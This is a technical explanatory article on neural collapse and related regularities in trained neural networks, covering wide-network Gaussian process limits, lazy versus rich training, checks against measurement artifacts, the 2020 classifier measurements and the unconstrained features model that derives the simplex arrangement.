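# Neural collapse and other regularities that training creates in neural networks

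## Random networks, trained networks and what counts as a regularity created by training

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, most of them weights. The weights start as random numbers, and training adjusts them step by step until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. Networks show regular structure both before and after training. Before training, probability theory explains this structure, because averages over many independent weights follow simple laws. After training, the weights are no longer independent, yet networks with different designs and training data develop some of the same simple patterns. The best known is neural collapse, in which a classifier's internal representations of examples in the same class converge almost to a single point. Researchers still disagree about how general such patterns are and how much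 they explain.

### A classifier and its training

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and assigns it to one of C classes, such as cat, dog or horse. Its neurons are arranged in layers. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer, adds a constant (the bias) and applies a fixed nonlinear function, usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The output is the neuron's activation. The number of neurons in a layer is the layer's width.

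The last hidden layer matters most for what follows. Its activations for an input x form a vector h(x), called the network's *features* for x. The final linear layer has one weight vector per class, and these vectors are the *classifier weights*. A class's score, or *logit*, is the dot product of its weight vector with h(x), plus a bias. The network predicts the class with the highest logit.

*Cross-entropy loss* measures how wrong the answer is. It exponentiates each logit, divides by the total to get probabilities, and takes minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class. Suppose a picture of a cat gets logits of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for horse. The probability of cat is 0.67 and the loss is 0.41. Multiplying all three logits by five leaves the answer the same but raises the probability to 0.993 and lowers the loss to 0.007. No finite logits bring the loss to exactly zero,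 so training can keep changing the weights long after the network classifies every training example correctly.

*Gradient descent* lowers the loss by small steps. It computes the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights the other way:

θ_new = θ − η∇L(θ)

where θ stands for all the parameters, L for the loss and η for the learning rate. A gradient over the whole training set is expensive, so *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD) uses a small random batch at each step. One pass through the data is an epoch. The batch gradient equals the full gradient plus noise that averages to zero, as Lavie, Levi and Kahn explain in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026). Momentum carries part of earlier steps over into the current one. *Adam*, a popular refinement, also divides each parameter's step by the typical recent size of that parameter's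 gradient, so that parameters with small gradients still move.

Most recipes add *weight decay*, which pulls all weights towards zero. Its two forms, coupled and decoupled, behave differently with Adam. Coupled decay adds the pull to the gradient, so Adam's division rescales it too and it shrinks weights with large gradients less. Decoupled decay shrinks every weight directly by the same fraction. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay strength of 0.1, that fraction is one part in 10,000 per step, and a weight with no gradient would keep 37% of its starting value after 10,000 steps. Adam with decoupled decay is called AdamW, which Lavie and colleagues describe as a very common default in large-scale training.

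### Why a random wide network is simple

Before training, the weighted sum inside a neuron with n inputs is

z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

with every weight an independent random draw. Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, give the weights mean zero and a variance proportional to 1/n. The sum then has many small independent terms, and the central limit theorem applies: whatever the distribution of the single terms, within mild conditions, their sum is nearly Gaussian.

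If a layer has 10,000 neurons whose activations all equal 1, and a coin toss sets each outgoing weight to +0.01 or −0.01, the weighted sum z could lie anywhere between −100 and 100. But the terms largely cancel, so the standard deviation of z is only 0.01 × √10,000 = 1. The exact probability that z falls between −2 and 2 is 95.6%, against 95.4% for a bell curve. With only 100 neurons and weights of ±0.1, it is 96.5%, which is already close. The weights must shrink as the layer widens because with weights of ±1, the 10,000-neuron layer would produce sums with a standard deviation of 100, and the next layer would magnify them again.

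The simplicity extends to pairs of inputs. For two inputs x and x′, the sums z and z′ in the same neuron are jointly Gaussian, and a single covariance K(x, x′) describes how they vary together. Lee and colleagues compute it layer by layer:

K_next(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_w² · E[φ(z) φ(z′)]

Here φ is the nonlinearity, σ_b² is the variance of the biases, σ_w² sets the scale of the weights, and E is the average over the Gaussian pair (z, z′) from the previous layer. A random function with this property is a Gaussian process. The formula doesn't use the labels, so in a wide random network the similarity between two images' features depends only on the similarity between their pixels. Images of the same class are therefore grouped together only as far as their pixels are already similar.

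Radford Neal proved in the 1990s that a random network with one hidden layer converges to a Gaussian process as the layer widens. Lee and colleagues extended the result to deep networks, and Hanin's *Random Neural Networks in the Infinite Width Limit as Gaussian Processes* (2021) proved it for general nonlinearities and weight distributions, with depth held fixed as the layers widen. *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (2018) notes that the finite-width networks used in practice may be very close to this limit, and *Quantitative CLTs in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) derives central limit theorems that quantify the remaining gap. These results concern the *random regime*, the state of a network at or near initialization.

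### Lazy and rich training

One might expect the simplicity to end with the first training step. In a certain limit it does not. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, studied how a gradient step on one example changes the output on another. For a network f with a single output the answer depends on

Θ(x, x′) = Σ (∂f(x)/∂θₚ) (∂f(x′)/∂θₚ)

summed over all parameters θₚ. This is the *neural tangent kernel*: a large value means that learning something about x′ also moves the prediction for x. In general Θ changes as the weights change. Jacot and colleagues proved that in the limit of infinite width, with their scaling of the weights, it has a fixed value at initialization and keeps that value throughout training. The network then behaves like a kernel method, an older kind of learning algorithm that predicts from a fixed table of similarities between examples. For squared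 error the whole course of training has an explicit solution, in which each component of the error decays exponentially at its own constant rate.

A network can learn even if its activations hardly change, because many small coordinated shifts can add up to a large change in the output. If the neurons in the 10,000-neuron layer feed the output through weights of ±0.01, and each activation shifts by 0.01 in the direction that raises the output, the output rises by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1. Each activation has changed by only one percent.

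Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, named this behavior *lazy training* and showed that it does not require a wide network. A model trains lazily when its path stays close to that of its linear approximation around the starting weights until training stops. Multiplying the output of almost any model by a large constant α causes this if the initial output is near zero, because tiny weight changes are then enough to fit the data. Usage varies a little. Sandbrink, Sarao Mannelli and Krzakala (2026), in *Thinking of Neural Networks Like a Physicist*, describe the lazy regime as one where only the last layer learns, whereas in Jacot's limit the lower layers contribute too.

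In *rich training*, by contrast, the features adapt to the data. A wide network can be made to train this way by shrinking its output weights, in the example from ±0.01 to ±0.0001. The initial output is then close to zero, and for the activations to contribute a shift of 1 to the output, each must change by about its own size. Karkada (2024), in *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes*, shows that well-behaved training of wide networks leaves only one setting to choose, the richness r. The change in a layer's vector of activations grows with the width n as n^r. Training is lazy at r = 0, and at r = 1/2 the change is as large as the vector itself. Networks of finite width move smoothly from lazy to rich training as r increases, but at infinite width training is lazy for every r below 1/2.

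*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a demonstration by Chizat and colleagues in which a network of 200 neurons learns to imitate one with three. With an output multiplier of 0.1, the weight vectors grow and gather around the three directions of the smaller network. With a multiplier of 30, the loss also falls, but the weight vectors barely move. For networks too large to plot this way, *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* (2019) measures the relative change in the tangent kernel between the start and end of training. In the lazy regime, this change is proportional to 1/(α√n), where α is the output multiplier and n is the network's width.

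Rich training undermines the random-regime laws because they assume that the weights are independent, and training can make them dependent. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its input, so the resulting changes to the sum z all have the same sign and add up where random terms would cancel. In the earlier example of a neuron with 10,000 weights of ±0.01, nudging every weight by 0.0001 in the direction of its input changes each weight by only one percent but moves z by a full standard deviation. A list of a trained network's weights can therefore look almost as random as before, even though the activations have changed greatly. Laws that assume independent weights may still hold after rich training, but that has to be shown separately. Theorists can also start from the mean-field limit, a different wide limit that allows for rich training by tracking the distribution of neurons.

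To test which regime describes networks in use, Chizat and colleagues compared ordinary and linearized training on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photographs in ten classes. A widened VGG-11, a convolutional image network, reached 89.7% test accuracy with ordinary training and 61.7% when linearized. A widened ResNet, another standard design, reached 91.0% and 56.7%. Part of this gap arose because the linearized networks were not fully optimized: they fitted only 61% and 55% of their own training data. A specially designed linearized network had reached 77.4% in other work, but that is still well below the accuracy of the ordinary networks.

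The lazy limit is, however, a fair description of some training. In Lee and colleagues' experiments with plain fully connected networks, the Gaussian process of a random network predicted about as well as networks trained by gradient descent, and its best setting often did better. Simon and colleagues also cite recent evidence that fine-tuning, the further training of a finished language model on a narrower task, stays close to linear. But Lavie and colleagues judge that practical networks often operate far from the lazy limit, and regularities that arise from changing features can appear only there.

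### Four checks

Simon and colleagues warn that most large-scale statistics of a network obey no simple, general law. Anyone who measures enough of them will find a few that follow a pattern, and some of those patterns will not come from training. A regularity is more likely to come from training if it is absent at initialization, recurs across random seeds and setups, and is not forced by the measurement method or built into the architecture.

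A regularity created by training should be absent at initialization. Repeating the measurement on an untrained network tests this, and without that control, training can be credited with something a random network also shows. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) examined sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few entries from a large dictionary. A language model writes an explanation of each entry, and a score measures how well the explanation identifies the text on which the entry is active. On the largest Pythia language model tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for trained and randomized versions overlapped. A control that replaced the input with noise scored near chance, so the scores probably reflect structure in the text that a random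 network passes along. Another statistic did separate the two versions, since dictionary entries became less tied to single words or word fragments in later layers only in the trained model.

The choice of random baseline also matters. Heap and colleagues compared the trained model with two baselines, one using its actual starting weights and the other using new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. The baseline with matched mean and variance resembled the trained model more closely, which suggests that some apparent effects of training are due to the overall size of the weights.

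A pattern that appears with one random seed may be an accident of that seed. It is a stronger candidate for a regularity created by training if it persists when the network's width, data or design changes. Simon and colleagues list several such patterns. For example, image generators with different architectures turn the same random noise into nearly identical pictures. Recurrence alone is not enough evidence, though, because measurement artifacts also recur very reliably.

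A regularity doesn't count as created by training if the measurement alone would produce it. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) reexamined the claim that networks converge on a common representation of the world as they grow. They found that common similarity scores are positive even for unrelated representations, with a baseline that grows with the ratio of width to the number of test examples. Many studies also report the best match over all pairs of layers, which makes high scores more likely for deeper networks, since two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs and two 48-layer networks have 2,304. Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the examples in one network, so that each input is paired with a random one, and using the resulting scores as the zero point. After this correction, most of the convergence in global similarity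 disappeared, but agreement about which inputs are near neighbors remained, even between vision and language models.

Plots can mislead in the same way. Researchers often plot the path of the weights during training along its principal components, the few directions in which it spreads most, and the curves look smooth and directed. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (2018) applies the method to 1,000 purely random steps in 10,000 dimensions and also gets smooth curves, very close to the cosine waves that theory predicts.

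A regularity counts as created by training only if the network's architecture does not already imply it. Some exact laws hold during training even though training does not create them. In a deep linear network, which has no nonlinearities, the difference between W₁W₁ᵀ and W₂ᵀW₂ for two consecutive weight matrices stays constant under gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Simon and colleagues trace this and similar laws to symmetries of the architecture. An example of such a symmetry is that doubling the weights into a neuron in a ReLU network and halving the weights out of it leaves the network's function unchanged. These laws hold for any data and labels, and the conserved quantity keeps the value it had at initialization. Measuring an untrained network would not show that the architecture implies such a law, because the law concerns change over time.

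The later sections apply these checks to the following regularities:

- neural collapse in the last layer of classifiers
- the growth of class separation from layer to layer
- the fading of the starting weights during training
- patterns in the spectra and alignment of weight matrices
- the relation between the sharpness of the loss and the learning rate
- counterparts of these patterns in language models

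## Measurements of image classifiers at the end of training

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) first reported neural collapse from measurements of image classifiers, in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*. They followed the classifiers into the *terminal phase of training*, when training error is about zero but the training loss is still falling. Across many standard combinations of network and dataset, the features and classifier weights moved towards one symmetric arrangement. They point out that a statistician would have expected little order in this phase. A network with far more parameters than it needs can fit its training set in many ways, and standard arguments suggest that noise in the data then causes disproportionately large changes in the fitted parameters. By this reasoning, the final classifier should look arbitrary and differ greatly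 between datasets and architectures.

### The 2020 experiments

The seven datasets were MNIST (handwritten digits), FashionMNIST (items of clothing), SVHN (house numbers), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10 (small photographs), and ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes). Every class in a dataset had the same number of training images, which for ImageNet meant keeping only 600 per class. The networks came from three convolutional families, VGG, ResNet and DenseNet, and had more layers for the harder datasets.

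Papyan and colleagues minimized cross-entropy using SGD with momentum of 0.9 and weight decay. They trained for 300 epochs on ImageNet and 350 on the other datasets, cutting the learning rate tenfold twice. They used no data augmentation, the common practice of randomly cropping or flipping images, so the training images were the same in every epoch.

They tried 10 learning rates for each network family on ImageNet and 25 on each of the other six datasets, which makes 3 × 10 + 6 × 3 × 25 = 480 trained models. For each of the 21 pairs of dataset and family, they selected the model with the lowest test error at the last epoch. The total allows for only one run per setting, so the experiments test whether the pattern recurs across datasets and designs, but not across random seeds.

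They defined the terminal phase as beginning when training accuracy reached 99.9%, or 99.6% on ImageNet. They did not require 100% because several of the datasets contain mislabeled images, which can keep a network from fitting every image.

### The four properties

Write h for the features of one training image, μ_c for the average features of class c, and μ_G for the average over all classes. Two covariance matrices describe how the features spread:

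Σ_W = average over all images of (h − μ_c)(h − μ_c)ᵀ

Σ_B = average over all classes of (μ_c − μ_G)(μ_c − μ_G)ᵀ

Σ_W measures the spread of features around their own class mean, and Σ_B measures the spread of the class means around the overall mean. Their sum is the total covariance of the features.

NC1, or variability collapse, is the statement that Σ_W → 0 as training continues. Papyan and colleagues plotted a relative version of it,

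Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†) / C

where Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries and Σ_B† is the pseudoinverse, which inverts Σ_B only along the directions in which class means differ. Dividing by the separation between classes matters because all the features can grow or shrink together without any change in how well they separate. The plotted number fell during training and kept falling well into the terminal phase.

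Once the class means form a simplex, the number is almost the average squared distance between a feature vector and its class mean, divided by the squared length of a centered class mean. With ten classes, a value of 0.01 means that a typical image's feature vector is about a tenth of that length away from its class mean. The calculation leaves out every direction in which the class means do not differ. With ten classes and 512 features, it includes nine directions and omits 503, so a value near zero does not strictly prove that Σ_W has vanished.

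Some later studies use the simpler ratio Tr(Σ_W)/Tr(Σ_B), which counts all directions. *CÆNL* (2026) warns that such a ratio differs from the 2020 statistic and cannot by itself verify the angles between class means or the classifier's alignment or decisions.

NC2 concerns the centered class means μ_c − μ_G. Their lengths become equal, and the cosine of the angle between any two of them approaches −1/(C−1). Papyan and colleagues tracked this with three quantities:

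- the standard deviation of the lengths divided by their average
- the standard deviation of the cosines over all pairs of classes
- the average of |cosine + 1/(C−1)| over all pairs

All three values also decreased for the classifier weights as training went on, which is consistent with the weights approaching equal lengths, equal angles and the widest possible spacing.

NC3, or self-duality, says that classifier weights and class means become the same vectors up to a common scale:

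‖ Wᵀ/‖W‖ − M/‖M‖ ‖ → 0

The match between the classifier weights and the centered class means is measured by the squared distance ‖Wᵀ/‖W‖ − M/‖M‖‖². The rows of W are the classifier weights, the columns of M are the centered class means, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The squared distance is 0 for a perfect match and 2 for two unrelated matrices. The architecture doesn't force W and M to match, since W consists of trainable parameters and M of averages over activations. "Prevalence of neural collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training" (2020) includes plots in which the squared distance declines during training.

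NC4 says that the network ends up choosing the class whose mean is nearest:

argmax_c (w_c · h + b_c) = argmin_c ‖h − μ_c‖

For this property Papyan and colleagues used test images and plotted the share on which the two rules disagree, which tended to zero. Part of this agreement is simple algebra. The squared distance to a class mean expands to

‖h − μ_c‖² = ‖h − μ_G‖² − 2(μ_c − μ_G) · (h − μ_G) + ‖μ_c − μ_G‖²

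The first term is the same for every class, and under NC2 the last term is too. The nearest class mean is therefore the one with the largest dot product in the middle term. A classifier whose weights are proportional to the centered class means, with matching biases, picks that class.

In *Optimizer Choice Matters for the Emergence of Neural Collapse*, Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained about 3,900 networks. They found that NC4, the agreement of a network's predictions with the nearest class mean, held whenever training accuracy approached 100%, whether or not the other three properties of neural collapse did. NC4 is therefore weak evidence for the other three.

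### The simplex for 3, 10 and 1,000 classes

The standard simplex consists of the C columns of the matrix

M* = √(C/(C−1)) · (I − (1/C)·11ᵀ)

where I is the identity matrix and 11ᵀ is a matrix of ones. Any rotated or rescaled copy also counts. For C = 3 the first column is √1.5 · (2/3, −1/3, −1/3), which has length 1, and its dot product with the second column is −1/2. The three vectors lie in a plane at 120 degrees to each other. For C = 10 the cosine is −1/9, an angle of about 96 degrees. For C = 1,000 it is about −0.001, which is barely more than a right angle.

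With many classes, NC2 therefore requires little more than nearly perpendicular class means, which are easy to achieve in a high-dimensional space. Two random directions in 2,048 dimensions have a cosine of zero on average, with a standard deviation of 1/√2048 ≈ 0.022. The ideal cosine for 1,000 classes is well within one standard deviation of zero.

Subtracting the average from a set of random vectors (centering them) brings them closer to a simplex. *Symmetric Neural-Collapse Representations with Supervised Contrastive Loss* (2023) proves that centering any set of perpendicular vectors of equal length produces an exact simplex. If K such vectors have length 1, then after centering each has squared length 1 − 1/K and each pair has dot product −1/K, so every cosine is −1/(K−1). Independent random vectors in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular and nearly equal in length, so after centering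 they almost form a simplex. For 1,000 of them in 2,048 dimensions, the cosines differ from the ideal −1/999 by an average of about 0.02. For ten in 512 dimensions, the average difference from the ideal −0.111 is about 0.04.

Class means in an untrained network are not independent random vectors, because images with similar pixels have similar features. A low NC2 value is therefore a regularity created by training only if the same network had a higher value before training. This was true of the small networks that Zhao and colleagues trained. In one setting, training with SGD reduced the distance of the class means from a perfect simplex by 63%.

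### What centering alone guarantees

Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, a study of language models, stresses an identity that removes one common kind of evidence for a simplex. If K vectors v₁, …, v_K have the same length r and add up to zero, as centered vectors do, then

0 = ‖v₁ + … + v_K‖² = K r² + Σ_{j≠k} v_j · v_k

The last sum has K(K−1) terms, so the average dot product is −r²/(K−1) and the average cosine is exactly −1/(K−1) for any arrangement. The same expansion explains why a simplex has the widest equal spacing. Without centering, the squared length on the left is at least zero, so the average cosine of equal-length vectors cannot fall below −1/(K−1).

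Four unit vectors in a plane, at 10, −10, 170 and 190 degrees, add up to zero. Of the six pairs, two are 20 degrees apart (cosine 0.94), two are 160 degrees apart (−0.94) and two are opposite (−1). The average cosine is −1/3, the same as for four points of a simplex, but the vectors form two tight bundles pointing in opposite directions.

*Ablating Archetypes* (2026) shows how much centering can change the average cosine between cluster centers. Centering lowered it from 0.298 to −0.001 in activations of the vision model DINOv2, and from 0.362 to 0.002 in a small Pythia language model. It moved the reference point without changing the networks. Abrahao had used average cosines as evidence for a simplex in an earlier version of the study, but withdrew those claims.

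The 2020 measurements mostly avoid this problem because Papyan and colleagues plotted the standard deviation of the cosines and their average absolute deviation from −1/(C−1). Positive and negative errors cannot cancel in either measure. For the four vectors above, these measures are 0.90 and 0.85, while both are zero for a true simplex. The identity applies to the class means in the 2020 study because, with equally large classes, the overall average of the features is also the average of the class means. An average cosine near −1/(C−1) would therefore have added no information beyond the equal lengths.

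Even the average cosine is informative for the classifier weights, because Papyan and colleagues did not center them, so they don't have to add up to zero. The evidence for NC1 and NC3 does not depend on average cosines. The 2020 evidence is weakest for NC2 on ImageNet, because a simplex differs little from random directions when there are 1,000 classes and the last layer is wide.

### Collapse as a matter of degree

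The definitions describe a limit that no real training run reaches. As Zhao and colleagues note, the measurements level off at small values above zero, and what counts as small varies with the measurement, the architecture and the dataset.

A network can reach high training accuracy without a small NC1 value. Suppose that the class means of a network with 1,000 classes form a simplex and NC1 is 1, so that the distance from a typical image to its class mean equals the length of a class mean. If the spread is even over the 999 directions in which the class means differ, its standard deviation in each direction is only about 3% of that length, while the boundary with any other class is about 71% of that length away. The network can then classify almost every training image correctly, although collapse is very incomplete.

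The angles can also be far from ideal. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) reports that in a network trained with ordinary cross-entropy, the closest two classifier weight vectors were 58.4 degrees apart. In a simplex with 100 or more classes, every pair is slightly more than 90 degrees apart. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the classifier weights already had balanced lengths, but the spread of features differed between easy and hard classes, and this gap widened steadily during training.

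Such results help explain why *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* argues that the feature layers of deep networks, when inspected, do not support the neural collapse hypothesis, which it takes to mean that variation within a class becomes irrelevant. Measurements that level off above zero support this objection to the literal claim that within-class variance falls to zero, but they do not contradict the more modest finding that it shrinks greatly relative to the distance between classes.

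Zhao and colleagues propose judging collapse on a scale that runs from the untrained network's values to the lowest values from any run. Their main experiments trained two nine-layer networks on three small image datasets for 200 epochs. The table gives results for SGD and AdamW. The starting values were calculated from the percentage changes they report, and the rows marked "2020 recipe" come from a ResNet9 on FashionMNIST.

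| Network | NC1 | NC2 | NC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | about 7 | about 0.79 | about 1.41 |
| SGD, 2020 recipe | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| AdamW, 2020 recipe | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| SGD, run with the lowest NC3 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| AdamW, run with the lowest NC3 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.49 |

NC3 starts at √2, as expected for unrelated matrices (the distance here is not squared). An NC3 of 0.13 corresponds to a cosine of 0.99 between the classifier weights and the class means, each flattened into one vector. An NC3 of 0.49 corresponds to a cosine of 0.88.

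The best AdamW run has the lowest NC1 and NC2 in the table, yet its classifier weights are clearly misaligned with its class means. Zhao and colleagues call this *partial neural collapse* and attribute it to the form of weight decay. It contradicts the original account, in which four properties emerge together. Whether a run counts as collapsed also depends on the NC3 threshold. Harun and colleagues had concluded from NC3 values of around 0.5 that AdamW does produce neural collapse, while Zhao and colleagues regard similar values as evidence that it does not.

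### Replications with other networks and losses

Long training does not always bring the values down. In *Neural Collapse Dynamics*, Rupa (2026) trained a plain fully connected network on MNIST with Adam and cross-entropy. Training accuracy reached 100% at epoch 10, but the ratio Tr(Σ_W)/Tr(Σ_B) was still above 0.076 after 600 epochs. At that ratio, the distance from a typical image to its class mean is more than a quarter of a class mean's length. In the main experiments, after 200 epochs, Rupa switched from cross-entropy to squared error, which penalizes the squared difference between the logits and targets of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The ratio then fell below 0.01 at about epoch 300.

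This shows that reaching the terminal phase is not enough to produce strong collapse within a practical training time. It does not refute the 2020 results, which came from convolutional networks trained with SGD. Rupa's runs also supply some of the missing repetition across seeds. A ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 with SGD and the same switch of loss fell below 0.01 at epoch 660 with all three seeds.

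The choice of cutoff for collapse can create spurious patterns. Rupa recorded the average length of the feature vectors at the moment of collapse and found it nearly constant for a given network and dataset. The average also seemed smaller for ReLU than for smoother nonlinearities such as GELU, but the ReLU networks had met a cutoff of 0.01 and the GELU networks a looser cutoff of 0.05. When both used a cutoff of 0.05, the ReLU average rose from 1.08 to 1.81 and overlapped with GELU's 2.12.

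The loss function also affects which parts of neural collapse appear. *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) compares several losses on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 using the effective rank of the class means, which reflects both how many directions the means occupy and how evenly they spread across them. A simplex has an effective rank of 9 for ten classes and 99 for a hundred. Networks trained with a loss that normalizes features and classifier weights to equal length reached 9.0 and 99.0. Supervised contrastive learning, which pulls features of the same class together and pushes different classes apart before a classifier is trained on those features, reached 9.0 on CIFAR-10 but only 66.7 on CIFAR-100. It shrank the within-class variance more than the other losses did, but the classifier weights did not align with the features.

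Vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, have received less attention, but in preliminary runs on them Zhao and colleagues found largely the same results as for convolutional networks. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, computed eight measures of NC1 to NC3 for a VGG-13 and for fine-tuned vision transformers. They wanted to predict which methods would best detect inputs unlike the training data. Methods that rely on class means and decision boundaries did better in more strongly collapsed networks. A predictor fitted to the eight measures on VGG-13 networks also worked on ResNet-18 networks, where its shortlist of methods came 55 to 80% closer to the best available choice than the strongest single method did. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier took all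 eight measures on training images, and they note that collapse often does not appear on test images.

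## Theory of the last layer: why the symmetric arrangement minimizes the loss

Measurements show that very different image classifiers move towards the same arrangement, and a simplified problem explains much of why. It ignores every layer except the last and lets the optimizer choose the features of each training example directly, as if the earlier layers could turn any picture into any vector. The features and classifier weights that minimize the loss then form an exact simplex, which can be proved in a few steps.

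### The unconstrained features model

Suppose there are N training examples, C classes and d numbers in each feature vector. The classifier weights are the rows of a C × d matrix W, and the features are the columns of a d × N matrix H. The product Z = WH contains all the logits, one column per example. The *unconstrained features model* is the problem of choosing W and H to minimize

average cross-entropy of WH + (λ/2)(‖W‖² + ‖H‖²)

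where λ is the strength of the penalty. The formula contains the labels but not the pictures. The penalty plays the role of weight decay. Without it there would be no minimum, because no finite logits bring cross-entropy to zero.

Mixon, Parshall and Pi introduced the model in *Neural collapse with unconstrained features* (2020), using squared error instead of cross-entropy and no penalty. Fang, He and colleagues used cross-entropy in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (2021) and capped the average squared lengths of the weights and features. They proved that when all classes are the same size, every global minimum is a simplex. Zhu, Ding and colleagues proved the same for the penalized form, with a bias added, in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (2021). They also described the rest of the loss surface.

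The features are treated as free variables because large networks can fit almost any outputs on their training examples. The penalty on H needs a separate justification, since ordinary weight decay acts on weights, not features. Zhu and colleagues point out that if the inputs are bounded, small weights in every layer also keep the features small. They checked this by training a ResNet-18 with the penalty moved from the earlier layers to the features. Collapse was similar, and test accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 77.9%, compared with 78.4% under ordinary weight decay. The squared form of the penalty does matter, however, since Fang and colleagues show that neural collapse disappears from their model if the limit on the features uses any other power.

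### Deriving the simplex

The derivation is easiest with one example per class, so that N = C and Z is a square matrix. It requires at least as many feature dimensions as classes.

Many pairs W and H produce the same logits, and the first step is to find the cheapest pair. Suppose a weight w and a feature h must multiply to 4. Choosing w = h = 2 costs (λ/2)(4 + 4) = 4λ, while w = 4 and h = 1 costs 8.5λ. In general the cheapest way to reach a product s is to split it evenly, at a cost of λs. A matrix breaks up into independent directions of this kind through its singular value decomposition, so the cheapest factorization of Z costs λ‖Z‖_*, where the *nuclear norm* ‖Z‖_* is the sum of the singular values. What remains is a problem in Z alone:

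minimize (average cross-entropy of Z) + λ‖Z‖_*

Unlike the original problem, this one is convex: the average of several candidates never has a higher loss than the candidates have on average.

The second step uses symmetry. Renaming the classes reorders the rows and columns of Z in the same way and leaves both terms unchanged. Take any Z, form all of its renamed versions and average them. By convexity the result is at least as good as the original. It has one common value on the diagonal and another everywhere else, so it equals aI + bJ, where J is the matrix of ones. Cross-entropy ignores b, because adding the same number to all logits of an example does not change the probabilities. The nuclear norm does depend on b, and it is smallest when every column adds up to zero. This leaves

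Z = a(I − J/C)

*Imbalance Trouble* (Thrampoulidis, Kini and colleagues, 2022) proves that the convex problem has only one solution, so a less symmetric matrix cannot also be optimal.

The last step is to factor Z back into W and H. The even split makes W equal to the transpose of H, so the classifier weights coincide with the features (NC3). It also gives WWᵀ = Z, so every weight vector has squared length a(1 − 1/C) and every pair has dot product −a/C. The cosine between any two weight vectors is therefore −1/(C−1), as in a simplex (NC2).

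With several examples per class, NC1 follows from a shorter argument. For a fixed W, the features of each example in a class minimize the same function. The squared penalty ensures that this function has a unique minimizer, so all examples in the class must have the same features. NC4 then follows from the algebra of nearest class means.

The size of the simplex depends on λ. The gap between the correct logit and each wrong one is a, so the total loss is

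ln(1 + (C−1)e^(−a)) + λ(C−1)a

Setting the derivative to zero shows that at the optimum the probability of each wrong class is exactly λ, and that

a = ln(1/λ − (C−1))

For C = 3 and λ = 0.01, a is ln 98, or about 4.58. The correct logit is 3.06 and the two wrong ones are −1.53. The correct class gets a probability of 0.98 and each wrong class gets 0.01. Raising λ shrinks the simplex without changing its shape, until a reaches 0 at λ = 1/C. When λ is at least 1/C, W and H are zero and all classes get the same probability. With 100 classes, this already happens at λ = 0.01. If each class has n examples instead of one, the same formulas hold with λ√n in place of λ.

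### Whether gradient descent finds the minimum

The problem in W and H is not convex, so gradient descent might stop somewhere other than the symmetric arrangement. For example, the gradient is zero at W = H = 0, because changing only one of the two matrices leaves all the logits at zero. But if both matrices grow to a small size ε in matching directions, the penalty rises by λε² while the cross-entropy falls by about ε²/C. When λ is below 1/C, the total loss therefore falls, so this point is a saddle and not a minimum.

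Zhu and colleagues proved that when all classes are the same size and there are more dimensions than classes, every critical point other than a global minimum has such an escape direction. By an earlier general theorem, gradient descent from a random start almost surely avoids such points. Thrampoulidis and colleagues extended the result to classes of unequal size and to equal numbers of dimensions and classes.

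Zhu and colleagues reasoned that if the loss surface has only one kind of minimum, the choice of optimizer should make no difference. They trained ResNet-18 networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with SGD, Adam and L-BFGS, a method that also estimates curvature. All their measures of collapse fell towards zero with all three optimizers.

The landscape theorem describes the surface of the penalized loss, so it explains collapse only for optimizers that descend that loss. AdamW does not follow the gradient of that loss because its weight decay is decoupled, and collapse stayed partial in the AdamW runs of Zhao and colleagues. They also studied a simplified relative of AdamW that uses only the sign of each gradient entry, and proved that even in the unconstrained features model, the sum of the classifier weight vectors settles at a nonzero value. In a simplex, that sum is zero.

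Training can also reach the simplex without a penalty. In the version that Mixon and colleagues studied, infinitely many choices of W and H have zero loss, most of them are not collapsed, and the starting point determines which one training reaches. While W and H are near zero, gradient descent exponentially amplifies the part of them in which features match the classifier weights and the weights add up to zero, while the rest hardly grows. The proof covers runs that start exactly in this matched state and an approximation to early training. For ordinary small random starts, Mixon and colleagues relied on simulations with three classes, three examples per class and 15 dimensions, in which runs that started closer to zero ended closer to collapse.

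Since the theory gives the optimal classifier weights in advance, the last layer should not need training. Zhu and colleagues tested this by fixing the weights to a simplex from the start. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the resulting ResNets were as accurate as networks with a trained last layer. Cutting the number of features to the number of classes did not hurt accuracy either, and it removed about a fifth of the parameters of a ResNet-18.

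### Unequal classes

The symmetry step fails when some classes have more examples than others, because renaming the classes then changes the loss. The simplex no longer minimizes the loss in this case, but the argument for NC1 still holds because it doesn't depend on comparing classes.

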